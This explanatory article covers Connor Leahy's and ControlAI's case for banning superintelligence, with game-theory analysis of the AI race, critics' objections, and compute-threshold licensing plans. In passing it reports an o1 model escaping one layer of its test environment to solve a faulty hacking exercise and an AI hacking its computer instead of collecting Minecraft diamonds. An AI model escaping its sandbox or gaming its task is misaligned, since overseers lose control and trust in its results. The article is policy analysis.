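# Connor Leahy, Conjecture and ControlAI on why deliberate coordination over AI is possible

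## Who is Connor Leahy, and what does he think drives the AI race?

Connor Leahy is a German-American AI researcher and entrepreneur who now campaigns for a legal ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people, and even humanity as a whole, at nearly every intellectual task. He argues that human incentives, institutions and beliefs drive the race to build it, so people can end it. Ending it would require coordination, in which several parties change what they do together because each has reason to expect that the others will too.

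Companies, and increasingly states, are racing to build more capable AI because each fears that another will do it first. They usually say their goal is artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Definitions vary, but Leahy uses the term for AI that can do any intellectual task a person can do on a computer. Superintelligence refers to AI more capable than AGI.

### From EleutherAI to ControlAI

Leahy came to the subject as a student. In 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, an early large language model (a program that learns to predict text), but at first withheld the full version. Leahy built a setup in his dorm room to train something similar. In a 2026 podcast interview, Modern CTO's *Confronting Plummeting Birth Rates & Banning Superintelligence with Connor Leahy*, he recalls why GPT-2 shocked him. Earlier programs learned from data that engineers had assembled for the task, so a Go program learned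 by playing the board game. GPT-2 could learn from any text, and such models picked up more patterns when their makers gave them more text and compute. Compute is the computing work that goes into training or running an AI, and engineers count it in FLOPs, or single arithmetic operations.

In July 2020, Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao founded EleutherAI, a research group that set out to make an open reproduction of OpenAI's GPT-3. The group released a large training dataset, The Pile, that December, and then several free models. One of them, GPT-J-6B, was the largest open-source GPT-3-style model when it came out in June 2021. Leahy therefore spent about two years spreading the technology whose most powerful form he now wants to outlaw, and he describes the race partly as an insider.

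Conjecture, the company he co-founded in March 2022 and ran as chief executive, had a different aim. The explainer *What is Conjecture's research agenda?* describes its main programme, "Cognitive Emulation", as an attempt to build AI with bounded capabilities that reasons in ways people can follow and control. Today's strongest models reach their answers in opaque and possibly very alien ways. A successful emulation would, for example, play chess well for the same reasons human players do.

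Leahy spent more of his time on politics from 2023. In March he signed the open letter asking AI labs to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and in November he attended the first international AI Safety Summit. He also worked with ControlAI, a nonprofit whose campaigns Andrea Miotti has led since 2023. According to its home page, *Superintelligent AI*, ControlAI now aims to prevent human extinction by prohibiting the development of superintelligent AI. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) urges governments to do this now rather than wait for another warning shot.

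Sources disagree on whether Leahy co-founded ControlAI. Longterm Wiki's *Personnel* lists him as a co-founder from November 2023, but the entry rests on an automated check of a single source. The better-supported account is that Miotti founded ControlAI and Leahy was an adviser until 2026.

In March 2026 Leahy published a retrospective on Conjecture, announcing that the project was ending and that he was joining ControlAI as its US director. His other statements help explain the move. In the roadmap *Conjecture*, Leahy and Alfour set out the company's plans for 2025 and beyond, and predicted that AI on its current path would progress until it could replace all of humanity, a transition that people would be unlikely to survive. In 2026 Leahy told Modern CTO that three generations of the best mathematicians, scientists and philosophers might perhaps learn to control a superintelligence. A small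 company with a safer design cannot make its rivals wait that long, but a law might.

### A diagnosis and a plan

*The Compendium* (2024), by Leahy, Gabriel Alfour, Chris Scammell, Miotti and Adam Shimi, explains what the danger is and where it comes from. *A Narrow Path* (2024), which Miotti wrote with Tolga Bilge, Dave Kasten and James Newport, sets out ControlAI's plan for the laws and international agreements that would hold off superintelligence.

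When they announced *The Compendium*, Leahy and colleagues wrote that most of its points had appeared before, but that nobody had put the whole worldview into one document. Leahy gave further reasons for writing it in *Connor Leahy on Why Humanity Risks Extinction from AGI*, an interview published on 22 November 2024 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies. He said the existing arguments were scattered across blog posts and interviews, used needless jargon, and were aimed at readers who already shared the philosophy. He also thought few people had written plainly about the politics.

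Leahy uses "politics" mainly to mean a disagreement among people who warn about AI. Members of the AI safety movement tell policymakers in Washington that AI could kill everyone, but when the policymakers ask whether they should ban it, they say no. Leahy's explanation is that the movement includes both people who want to stop AGI and people who want to build it themselves, and that the two camps mistake each other for allies. He wants to "drive a wedge" between them because he thinks factions can't coordinate if they don't know they disagree.

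### Who is racing, and why

On the front page of *The Compendium*, Leahy and colleagues write that ideologically motivated companies are racing to build AI smarter than humans, that Big Tech backs them, and that nation states are now joining in. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Leahy expands on this by describing five groups, which he admits overlap.

The utopists believe that AGI will bring about a paradise if the good guys build it, and they think they are the good guys. Leahy counts Anthropic among them, along with many people at OpenAI and many effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. The utopists started the race when DeepMind and OpenAI were small companies with an odd ambition. Big tech joined later because AI means power. By the time of the interview, corporations were paying for most of the race, with Amazon funding Anthropic,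 Google funding DeepMind, and Microsoft funding OpenAI.

The other groups matter less in his account. Accelerationists believe that technology is a moral good and that nobody should hinder it. Zealots, a small camp, want AI to replace humanity. Leahy counts among them the computer scientists Richard Sutton and Jürgen Schmidhuber and Google co-founder Larry Page, who he says accused Elon Musk of speciesism for not wanting AI to eradicate humans. Opportunists follow money and power, and were in blockchain before AI.

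The utopists came first, which matters to the argument. Leahy says a hard-nosed Wall Street analyst would have made little sense of the early AGI companies, so profit alone cannot explain why the race began. Émile Torres, a philosopher whom Naked Capitalism's *Coffee Break* (2025) quotes at length, also says that the builders of AGI wanted utopia at first and that profit became a significant driver later. Torres, who is well outside Leahy's campaign, blames a cluster of Silicon Valley beliefs known by the acronym TESCREAL.

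Leahy considers big tech "more evil" than the utopists but more predictable, and therefore easier to regulate, whereas someone who expects paradise can justify almost any harm on the way. If AGI were far off, he would welcome the corporations absorbing the utopists. But he fears that the utopists will persuade the corporations, and then governments, that AGI is near. He accuses Anthropic, the funder Open Philanthropy and parts of the research organisation RAND of attempting this by urging the United States to reach AGI before China, under what they call an "entente" strategy.

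Leahy thinks incentives drive the race as well as motives. Whatever a developer believes, it has an individual incentive to keep racing, because if it stops, the others will carry on without it. Leahy calls this kind of competition, which leads everyone to an outcome nobody wants, "Moloch", after an ancient god associated with child sacrifice. The name reached AI circles through a 2014 essay by the blogger Scott Alexander.

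A selection effect adds to the incentive. When a careful company drops out, whoever cares least about the danger takes its place. The same effect applies to individuals. A researcher who cared enough about extinction to refuse to build AGI would leave OpenAI or Anthropic, or never join, so the staff who remain are people who find the work acceptable.

Leahy draws a conclusion about evidence from this. If the head of an oil company told him that climate change was no great problem, he would not change his mind at all, since nobody who thought otherwise would have the job. The reasoning is sound as probability. A statement supports a claim only to the extent that the speaker is likelier to make it when the claim is true than when it is false:

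$$\frac{P(\text{reassurance} \mid \text{AGI is safe})}{P(\text{reassurance} \mid \text{AGI is dangerous})}$$

For a chief executive whose job requires optimism, the ratio is close to 1, and the reassurance should move nobody.

But the same reasoning gives extra weight to warnings, because they go against the speaker's interest, and Leahy often points out that the heads of AI companies have said their products could lead to extinction. That is hard to reconcile with a filter that lets through only people who do not care. The job seems more likely to select for people who believe in the danger and trust themselves to handle it, which is close to how he describes the utopists. Resignations are mixed evidence too. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Out of control*, from September 2026, reports that another AI researcher had quit with a warning of existential risk, while industry insiders demanded enforceable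 treaties and a global licensing regime for superintelligence. Leahy's account predicts the resignation but does not explain the insiders' demands as well, at least when they come from people still in their jobs.

### Why he blames the racers anyway

Leahy says that most bad things happen because of power structures, orders and market forces, and seldom because one person decides to be evil. He adds that, as a German, he knows how decent people behave inside a bad system. But he doesn't excuse the individuals involved, and tells anyone racing towards AGI that "you are an agent of Moloch", even if racing is the rational response to their local incentives.

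The two positions fit together because Leahy thinks people caught in a race can do more than follow its incentives. They can call for help. If he were Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, he would tell the president that he cannot stop alone and that the government must stop everybody. He would also bring in the unions, build a coalition and found a political party. He blames those who do none of this and use the race as their excuse.

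His interviewer, Gus Docker, objects that company heads *have* gone to the US government. In response, Leahy cites the Senate testimony of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Altman had written in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was a grave threat to humanity's survival. Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted the line at a hearing and took it to be about jobs. Leahy says Altman replied that this was exactly what he had meant. That account is too harsh, because Altman talked about jobs and evasively left the senator's reading uncorrected, but did not endorse it. Leahy thinks AI companies are using the tobacco and oil industries' method of calling for more studies, offering voluntary commitments and stalling.

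### The case for taking part

Sorting people by motive is the most contestable part of the diagnosis. In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan asks whether Torres's acronym is informative. The same question applies to "utopist", which covers both a founder who expects paradise and an engineer who thinks AGI is coming anyway and would like it to go well. Justen, in *A guide to the AI tribes*, sorts the camps by worldview and finds people who belong to more than one. The man most responsible for warning the world about extinction from AI, for example, also helped to launch DeepMind. (Justen discloses that his employer takes money from the former Open Philanthropy, one of Leahy's targets.) Leahy himself speaks mildly of rank-and-file engineers, telling Modern CTO that those he knows are "mostly normal people" who do not want their products to hurt children and do not know how to prevent it. Incentives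 and selection affect normal people too, so the diagnosis can hold even if some people are sorted wrongly. His advice about whom to regulate, and how, depends more on sorting them correctly.

Many of those normal people say they take part because it makes the outcome safer. They reason that powerful AI is coming whatever any one company does, and that if careful developers withdraw, careless ones will build it first. So they think people who take the danger seriously should work at the frontier, where they can study the strongest systems and influence the standards others follow. Anthropic has long defended its existence in roughly these terms.

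Leahy calls this the main argument of "the exact people that are going to kill us". He objects partly because the argument helps create the situation it describes, since every company can cite the others. The AI Now Institute, which does not share his view of AGI, makes a similar point in *The AGI Mythology*. It argues that talk of AGI makes AI seem inevitable, because if one company does not achieve AGI another supposedly will, and that this gives governments an excuse not to act.

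His deeper, technical objection is that nobody knows how to build a safe AGI, so it makes little difference who builds it. Engineers write ordinary software line by line, and eventually it becomes too complex for them to add new abilities. Leahy retells a former employee's story about the Oracle database, some 20 million lines of code in which any small change breaks thousands of tests and takes months to go in. Neural networks, the kind of program behind modern AI, mostly avoid that limit. Developers grow them from huge amounts of data, and they keep getting more powerful with more data and compute, even though the developers don't understand how they work inside. Companies' evaluations probe a network's behaviour by trial and error but cannot check its parts one by one, as software tests can. Leahy says that promising America will build the good AGI means promising software that solves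 politics, economics and moral philosophy without a single bug.

He also says the choice isn't theirs to make. When Docker asked whether anyone should ever build AGI, Leahy replied that humanity should decide democratically, and that it would be close to evil for him to impose even his own favourite future by building it first.

All this is a stronger argument against the industry as a whole than against any one company in it. Leahy concedes that nobody in Amodei's position could stop the race alone, and his own account of selection implies that a careful lab that closed tomorrow would leave the field to less careful ones. The case against that lab therefore depends on the technical question of whether work on today's models will yield ways of controlling stronger ones. Those who stay expect that it will, and if they are even partly right, it matters who leads. If Leahy is right, a careful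 leader adds little or no safety, and the only thing worth doing is to get everyone to stop together.

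## Why does he think the race can be stopped on purpose?

Leahy thinks everyone could agree to stop racing because the prize isn't worth having. States race to build a weapon because the winner can use it on the loser, but he expects a superintelligence to be an adversary of everyone, including its builder. If nobody can win, every racer has a reason to leave. In the podcast interview *AI, AGI, tech governance and tech power with Connor Leahy*, from Technology and Security, he denies that catastrophe is inevitable and calls it "a decision that people are making today".

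### An adversary and not a weapon

Leahy says people mistakenly picture a superintelligence as a slightly cleverer chatbot. He told the Future of Life Institute to imagine that the US government was sentient, far smarter than everyone on the planet, and out to get you. In The Great Simplification's *TGS 184 Connor Leahy Transcript* (2025), he also compares a superintelligence to the economy, which can make complex semiconductors that no individual could. He admits that this comparison is very simplified. It also leaves out that the economy needs willing people at every step, whereas a superintelligence might not.

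Leahy accepts that the usual objection to stopping, that China will build AGI if America doesn't, deserves an answer. But he believes nobody can yet build a safe AGI, and if he is right, the objection fails because "the only winner is AGI". He criticises Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who urged America to stay ahead, for arguing at length that AGI is near but saying only that we will muddle through on alignment, the problem of making an AI do what its makers intend.

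Leahy finds a parallel in the missile shield that President Reagan proposed in the 1980s. Some of its supporters, he says, believed it would let America fight and win a nuclear war. Carl Sagan and other scientists answered with nuclear winter, the prediction that smoke from burning cities would chill the whole planet and ruin the attacker too. Leahy's history is loose, as he credits a coalition called "the detente" with resisting the shield. Détente was the 1970s policy of easing tension between Washington and Moscow, and the shield programme ran until 1993. Still, the parallel shows that he has to persuade each side that victory itself would be fatal.

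The hacker George Hotz disputed that when he debated Leahy in 2023, arguing that many competing AIs would keep one another in check, so that none could dominate. AI short of superintelligence raises a harder problem, because it plainly *is* a weapon. Leahy told Technology and Security that a military gains an advantage by letting its drones decide to kill without human involvement, because its systems react faster. Each increase in capability may bring an advantage until the last one, and nobody knows in advance which increase that will be.

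### When holding back pays

A made-up example, not Leahy's, shows how much the incentive to race depends on the risk of catastrophe. Two developers each choose whether to hold or race. If both hold, each gets 3. If one races alone, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 1. But if either races, there is a probability *p* of a catastrophe, in which both get −100 instead. The table gives one developer's expected payoff, with the value for *p* = 10% in brackets.

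| | The other holds | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold** | 3 (3) | −100*p* (−10) |
| **Race** | 5 − 105*p* (−5.5) | 1 − 101*p* (−9.1) |

Against a developer that holds, racing pays only if

$$5 - 105p > 3, \quad\text{that is,}\quad p < \tfrac{2}{105} \approx 1.9\%.$$

If one developer races, the other always does better by racing too, by a margin of 1 − *p*. So when *p* is above 1.9%, the outcome is stable if both hold or both race, because neither developer gains by switching alone.

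Which outcome they reach depends partly on trust. Suppose one developer thinks the other will hold with probability *q*. Holding is then the better choice if

$$q > \frac{1-p}{104p-1}.$$

If the risk of catastrophe is 2%, the developer must be about 91% sure of the other side. That required confidence falls to about 46% at a 3% risk and about 10% at a 10% risk. The more dangerous both sides think the technology is, the less they need to trust each other. Verification, meaning ways for each side to check on the other, raises *q*, the developer's confidence in the other side.

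They also have to agree on *p*. A developer that puts the risk at 1% will race whatever the other does, and the other then does slightly better by racing too, even if it puts the risk at 10%.

Leahy told the Future of Life Institute that the AGI race is not a prisoner's dilemma, the standard puzzle in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does. The example supports him when the risk is above 1.9%, and game theorists would call it an assurance game. He also says that if China races, we die, and if we race too, we just die marginally faster. The example supports this only if catastrophe is certain or if a second racer adds to the danger, though the increase can be small. If one racer brings a 10% risk and a second pushes it above about 10.9%, holding is better even against a racer. An increase of that size is plausible, since competition leaves less time for safety work.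 A government that believed its racing would add this much risk would stop without any treaty, so campaigners would need to rely more on persuasion than on diplomacy.

### Saying so in public

Leahy advises racers to call for help, but this can work only if the desire for a halt is common knowledge, meaning that people know others want a halt and know that the others know it too. A hundred researchers who privately want a halt will do nothing if each thinks the other ninety-nine would object.

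In October 2023 Leahy and Gabriel Alfour attacked this kind of silence in an essay called *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*. They had heard the same reasoning from many people in AI safety, business and politics. These people said it would be great to stop AGI but infeasible, so they would push for something feasible. Asking for a halt as well would make others take them less seriously, so they would be tactical about what they said and avoid outright lies. Leahy and Alfour reply that hiding a belief in a way that predictably misleads people is lying. They also think this approach is self-defeating, because people who call a halt infeasible on the grounds that it falls outside the Overton window, the range of policies that seem respectable, help keep it there.

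Their main example was the responsible scaling policy, a company's own commitment to add safeguards or pause when its models reach set levels of capability. According to the essay, Anthropic's Dario Amodei used his company's policy to present a moratorium as the extreme option, and ARC, a safety research group, called its version a "pragmatic middle ground". People kept telling Leahy and Alfour that they were in the minority and that most of the safety community thought there was an acceptable way to continue.

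Leahy and Alfour wanted ARC and Open Philanthropy to announce that a sane world would stop all AGI progress, and that there was a more than 10% chance that everyone would die if it didn't stop. Safety staff inside the AI companies would repeat the message, followed by any company leaders who agreed. Then they would all coordinate openly against the organisations that kept racing. Leahy and Alfour admit that people who speak up will suffer for it at first.

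When Leahy and Gabe posted the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, the most upvoted reply objected to the word "lying". The commenter wrote that someone who wants a $20 minimum wage can honestly campaign for $15 because it is likelier to pass, unless they hide their preference for $20. The essay complained about exactly this kind of concealment. But by the commenter's standard, anyone who backed scaling policies as a second-best option and said so was honest. Paul Christiano, ARC's founder, whom the essay accused of the "loudest silence", did this the same day. In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, he wrote that a well-enforced global pause would reduce the risk further, but would be costly and politically hard.

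Another commenter, who had worked in animal advocacy, doubted that any social movement would have got far without compromise. Someone else thought an uncompromising group could be useful alongside groups that compromise.

The most damaging reply came from a commenter who asked whether most people at Open Philanthropy or on the companies' safety teams believed the proposed statement. If they didn't, the essay was treating honest disagreement as dishonesty. A more sympathetic commenter pointed out that Amodei had implied on a podcast that he put the chance of disaster at 10–25% but had left this out of his Senate testimony. That is some evidence that leaders hold back their views in public, but very little evidence of what everyone else thinks.

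In the payoff example, if people privately agree that *p* is high, candour lets each of them see that the others would hold. If they disagree about *p*, being candid will only reveal the disagreement, and only better evidence about the danger can help.

Leahy told the Future of Life Institute that most of the politicians and billionaires he meets have never had the argument explained to them, let alone rejected it. Much of what he recommends is therefore routine. For example, he praises a man who emails his local legislators a weekly summary of AI news and has got three meetings as a result.

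### The objection from complexity

Even if the explaining works and governments decide to act, Guillaume Verdon doubts that they would act well. He founded effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a movement for faster technological growth, under the name Beff Jezos. Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon* says that *Forbes* revealed him as the person behind that name. In diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), a transcript of a group discussion on Twitter, he says he wants to help the "techno-capital machine" along, and not hand its keys to "a few hall monitors".

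Verdon and Leahy debated for nearly three hours in February 2024. The show notes, MLStreetTalk's *Showdown Between e/acc Leader And Doomer* (2024), list adaptability, over-legislation and the dangers of centralised control among Verdon's themes.

The strongest form of the objection is that society is a complex adaptive system, made of many parts that react to one another, so its overall behaviour is hard to predict. Friedrich Hayek made the economic version of this case in 1945, arguing that no planner can gather the knowledge that prices collect from millions of people. Companies and their customers will respond to any rule in ways regulators did not foresee. A central regulator learns slowly and gets much of its information from the companies it regulates, which have a strong incentive to capture it. When it makes a mistake, there may be no competitor left to reveal the mistake, and the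 result is stagnation. A body strong enough to stop everyone else from building AI could also keep the technology for itself.

Verdon agreed that governments might have to ban some technologies, according to *my thoughts on the beff jezos connor leahy debate*, a critical viewer's notes posted on the forum LessWrong. He also agreed that policy and better institutions were worth having, but thought it was far too early to apply them to AI.

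Leahy answered that adaptation only works for those who survive their mistakes. If you keep rolling dice with no plan to stop or to remove the bad faces, he said, "eventually you roll death". If each new system carried a 1% chance of ruin, the chance of getting through a hundred would be 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. He pressed Verdon to say when the right time to act would be, and shouted that Verdon had no plan.

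The viewer who took the notes objected that nobody proposes to roll forever, and that people can stop when they see a real warning, such as an AI that was told to collect diamonds in the game *Minecraft* and hacked its own computer instead. One commenter replied that if astronomers found a comet with a 10% chance of hitting Earth in a hundred years, nobody would wait for the impact before preparing. The viewer answered that this assumes what Leahy had to prove, because everyone agrees that we shouldn't build something that will destroy the world, and the dispute is over whether AI will.

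The viewer is right that the dice argument doesn't show how dangerous each roll is. But Leahy has another reason not to wait. He told the Future of Life Institute that he expects the arrival of AGI to be mostly confusing, with so many strange events at once that nobody can agree on what is happening until it is too late to coordinate. If he is right, Verdon's side may never get the clear warning it is waiting for.

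Leahy also argued that competition depends on the limits society sets. A company may undercut its rival but may not burn down the rival's factory, and a market that allowed arson would not produce much growth. He said that libertarians, like house cats, depend on a system they neither understand nor appreciate.

A ban on superintelligence is also much narrower than a planned economy. This argument is analysis, and neither man is on record as making it. A planner has to know what millions of people want and what everything costs. A government that blocks one input to one product needs to know what the input is, who has it and how to detect its use, and can leave the rest of the economy to adapt. Hayek's objection therefore has much less force against a ban.

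The objection regains some of its force over time, because developers would adapt to the ban too. Leahy himself told the Future of Life Institute that, as far as anyone knows, a perfect algorithm might run human-level AI on a single laptop. If methods improved even part of the way towards that, a limit on computation would have to keep tightening, and the regulator would need more of the foresight and power that Verdon distrusts, while the worry about regulatory capture applies from the start.

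### Cloning, bombs and leaded petrol

Leahy argues that societies can hold back a technology, since they have done it before. He told Technology and Security that long before human cloning was possible, scientists met, agreed on a moratorium and built a treaty, and that humanity then did not clone people. He also cited the bans on biological, chemical and nuclear weapons.

Leahy's cloning example simplifies the history. Most of the laws came after scientists in Scotland announced Dolly, the cloned sheep, in 1997. A Council of Europe protocol of 1998 binds the countries that joined it, but the United Nations adopted only a non-binding declaration, in 2005. Even so, nobody is known to have cloned a person, which partly supports Leahy, since national laws and shared disgust were enough without a world treaty. But cloning was easy to give up. It promised little profit and no military advantage,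 and a cloned child would be hard to hide for long. AI is highly profitable, armies want it, and an outsider looking at a data centre cannot tell what its chips are computing.

Nuclear weapons are a closer match, because states wanted them badly. Treaties have slowed their spread but have not produced the ban that Leahy describes. Nine states have the bomb, and none has joined the treaty that outlaws it. Serious restraint came only after Hiroshima had shown what the weapon did. A state can also gain from owning bombs it never uses. If Leahy is right about superintelligence, nobody could own one safely, so a deal that let a few countries keep theirs would be useless, but no country that believed him would want one.

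The 1972 convention against biological weapons shows the risk of relying on trust. It had no inspection system, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme after signing it.

MLStreetTalk also list leaded petrol as a topic of the debate with Verdon. It is a better answer to the point about profit than cloning is, because companies made good money from lead, yet by 2021 every country had stopped selling leaded petrol for cars. But countries had substitutes, and they had decades to study the harm and correct the mistake. Leahy's best precedents come from technologies that gave people more time than he expects AI to allow. He told Technology and Security that AI moves in months while governments take years or decades, and that governments are getting slower.

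### Is it as hard as it looks?

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who later joined Google DeepMind, has given a careful account of why restraint tends to fail. In *On Technological Determinism* (2015), he argues that people can shape or refuse a technology in particular places and for a time, but that military and economic competition narrows their choice over longer periods and larger areas, because societies that adopt powerful tools outcompete those that do not. Japan kept most Western technology out for two centuries, until American warships arrived in 1853 and it had to modernise quickly.

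Dafoe's mechanism works only if adopters gain an advantage, so a tool that destroys its adopters would not spread that way for long. But companies and armies act on the advantage they *expect*, and they keep benefiting from weaker AI in the meantime. The argument therefore again depends on the size of *p* and whether the competitors agree on it.

Katja Grace (2026), in *An easy coordination problem?*, doubts that the competitive pressure is as strong as everyone assumes. She names four people who say that AI is a huge and imminent risk while racing to build it: Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei. She asks whether a pause would really fail to happen if they talked and decided that they all wanted one. They would also need China's leader, but she questions what the obstacle is, asking whether none of them has his phone number or anything he wants. The four are rich, powerful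 and clever, and one has been a world team champion at the board game Diplomacy, but she doesn't feel that they "are bringing their A game to this."

Grace asks questions but gives no evidence that a deal would hold. Leahy's account of selection suggests one way it could fail, since investors could replace a chief executive who paused, or put their money into a company that hadn't. Dafoe's theory doesn't answer her questions either, because it describes the effects of competition over decades, and she is asking about a handful of people who could meet next week. If they tried to agree and failed, everyone would at least know which of them had refused.

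## How would a ban on superintelligence be enforced?

If a few executives or presidents agreed to stop, each would want to know that the others had stopped. Nobody can measure intelligence directly, so the plans from Leahy's circle mostly limit the compute used to train an AI, which inspectors can measure.

### A ceiling on compute

Days before the first AI Safety Summit, *Taking control* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) called on governments to ban training any AI system with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Only a new international body, the Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), would be exempt. Its scientists would work in closed facilities on an isolated network where, free from competitive pressure, they would try to learn how to control powerful AI. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) had proposed the consortium earlier that month in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*.

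Miotti and Wasil also drafted a treaty that adds a lower threshold, at 10²¹ FLOP, above which developers would have to follow safety rules such as risk assessments and outside audits.

The thresholds are easier to picture in chips. Nvidia's H100, which many companies have used to train AI, does roughly 0.4 × 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, so 1,000 of them reach the ceiling in

$$\frac{10^{24}}{1{,}000 \times 0.4 \times 10^{15}} = 2.5 \times 10^{6}\ \text{seconds} \approx 29\ \text{days}.$$

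A single H100 reaches the lower threshold in the same 29 days. Miotti and Wasil correctly write that the vast majority of AI development needs far less than 10²⁴ FLOP, but a university group that rented one H100 for a month would still have to satisfy a regulator.

The ceiling was also well below the compute used to train the most advanced models at the time. By outside estimates, OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 20 times the ceiling, to train GPT-4, which it released in March 2023. The draft treaty would ban developing, possessing or using systems above the ceiling, with no exception for existing models, so OpenAI would have had to switch GPT-4 off. Miotti kept the same ceiling in a version of the paper dated 30 September 2025.

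Governments would also build a "kill switch". Officials would watch for signs of danger and, in an emergency, tell a company or its cloud provider to stop a training run or take a model offline. Every few months they would hold a drill. They might pretend that users had found a way to make ChatGPT carry out serious cyberattacks, and have OpenAI take it offline for a few minutes. A reader of ControlAI's later plan worried that a company would hesitate to do something so damaging to itself, and suggested giving the regulator control of the switch. Under either arrangement, nobody could recall a model once people had downloaded its weights, the numbers that training produces.

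### Who has to prove what

Between the two thresholds, a company could train a system only after giving regulators evidence that it was safe. Miotti and Wasil wanted this rule to replace responsible scaling policies, which Leahy was attacking the same month. They thought those policies put the burden of proof on the wrong party. A developer following one can keep developing a system until testers find a dangerous ability, whereas the builder of a nuclear plant has to show beforehand that the plant is safe enough.

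They also complained that the company decides how much risk to accept, that nobody outside can hold it to its word, and that it may break its own policy if it thinks a reckless competitor is getting ahead. If a test reveals a dangerous ability, they said, there is no proven way to remove it, and the policy may not commit the company to any particular response. They added that the tests can only look for dangers somebody has thought of, and that people often discover what a model can do long after its release.

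Some of this is now out of date. METR, which began as ARC's testing team, reports in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* that twelve companies had published such policies by December 2025. It found that the policies now include conditions for halting development if safeguards fall short. That partly answers the complaint about vagueness, but a company can still rewrite its own conditions.

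The alternative has a serious gap because, as Miotti and Wasil admit, experts do not know how to show that an advanced AI is safe. They suggest that a company might show, for example, that it understands how its model reaches conclusions, that the model cannot deceive people on its own initiative, and that tricking it into breaking its rules would cost more than $100,000. Nuclear regulators can set numerical limits on risk because engineers know how reactors fail. Experts lack similar knowledge about AI, so a demand for proof works as a ban. Regulators could reasonably approve a model far weaker than those already in use, but if they applied the rule strictly, the effective limit would be 10²¹ FLOP.

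### The ceiling has to keep falling

Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given ability. If that compute falls threefold every year, an ability that once took 20 times the permitted amount fits under the ceiling after

$$\frac{\ln 20}{\ln 3} \approx 2.7\ \text{years}.$$

At that rate, a developer could have matched GPT-4 legally by about the end of 2025.

A threefold gain each year is realistic. In 2024 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance in language models had been halving about every eight months, a 2.8-fold gain a year. DeepSeek's V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, did better than the original GPT-4 on most standard tests. Based on its published size and the amount of text it learned from, its training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a sixth of GPT-4's total. The two models were released 21 months apart, so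 that is also a gain of about 2.8-fold a year.

Miotti and Wasil foresaw the problem, and their treaty has governments meet every year to revise the ceiling. But small revisions would not be enough. Over 20 years, the period ControlAI later chose for holding off superintelligence, threefold annual gains would compound to a factor of about 3.5 billion. To keep the same abilities out of reach, governments would have to cut the ceiling to about 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, which one H100 can perform in less than a second. Algorithms will surely hit some limit before then, but nobody knows where it is.

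Models can also be improved after their main training. *Beyond the Threshold* points out that someone can teach a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP harmful skills in a particular field using a tiny fraction of the original compute. Models can also give better answers by working longer on each one, and a limit on training does not restrict this.

### What *A Narrow Path* adds

Miotti and colleagues published *A Narrow Path*, a three-phase plan, on 7 October 2024. In Phase 0, countries pass laws meant to prevent superintelligence for 20 years. In Phase 1, they set up international institutions so that rivalry does not destroy those laws. In Phase 2, scientists work out how to build powerful AI that stays under human control.

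Miotti explains the choice of 20 years in *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*, a Future of Life Institute interview with Gus Docker. He says that choosing a specific number made the planners ask whether each measure would last that long. He adds that governments are slow, and that he knows people who think 20 years is too short.

Because compute is an imperfect proxy, Phase 0 also bans certain kinds of AI regardless of size. Developers may not build an AI that can break out of its environment. Miotti's example is OpenAI's o1 model, which was given a faulty hacking exercise. The model got out of one layer of its test environment, started a new copy of the exercise and solved that copy, though it never left the server.

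They are not allowed to build "unbounded" AIs either, meaning ones whose abilities they cannot predict. A network that only scans images for cancer is bounded, and so is AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes. A general chatbot is unbounded, although Miotti thinks a developer could bound one in some respects, for instance by proving that it had learned no chemistry. That would be hard to prove about a model trained on much of the internet.

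ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a brief for American lawmakers, proposes a licensing scheme based on these ideas. A developer would need a licence to train a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and a data centre would need one to run more than 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. Anyone who built an application on a licensed model would have to declare its purpose. The regulator could fund itself with fees from the companies it licensed, which gives some support to the worry about regulatory capture. ControlAI wrote another version for other countries, in which the regulator could revoke licences, delete AI systems and pursue criminal charges against developers.

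The newer plan sets its training threshold at ten times the 2023 ceiling and requires a licence to exceed it, whereas the older plan banned training above its ceiling. GPT-4 would still have needed a licence under the newer plan.

Miotti also wants to limit the total computing power of each data centre, so that anyone cheating would need a long time to train a dangerous model. Arms controllers call this "breakout time". By the brief's figures, a data centre just below the licensing level, running without a pause, would need 10²⁵ ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10⁸ seconds, or a little over three years, to reach the training threshold. A dozen such centres could do it in about 100 days if working together didn't slow them down. Miotti says it would slow them a lot, because data moves much more slowly between sites than between neighbouring chips. *AI Breakout Time* proposes setting the whole limit so that even a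 skilled and well-funded team would need at least a fixed time to get from permitted AI to gravely dangerous AI. That would suit the purpose better than a fixed number of FLOP, but somebody would have to predict how fast such a team could work.

A separate test covers unexpected algorithmic advances. Officials would compare AIs with remote workers on the same tasks and treat any AI that did better as if it had crossed the compute threshold. This catches a small but capable model that a FLOP count would miss, but only after someone has built it, whereas an inspector can estimate compute beforehand.

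### The rule against AIs improving AIs

Phase 0 of the plan also forbids AIs from improving other AIs, a rule Miotti considers crucial. An AI that could improve itself or build a better successor might quickly escape every other limit.

Read literally, that rule would outlaw much ordinary software. Miotti and colleagues therefore applied it only to "found systems", programs that a computer finds by mathematical optimisation, rather than code that a person writes. A person may still improve an AI, and handwritten code may still optimise other handwritten code. The clearest violation would be GPT-4 helping considerably to develop GPT-5. Using AI to transcribe a meeting of AI developers or to design chips would be allowed.

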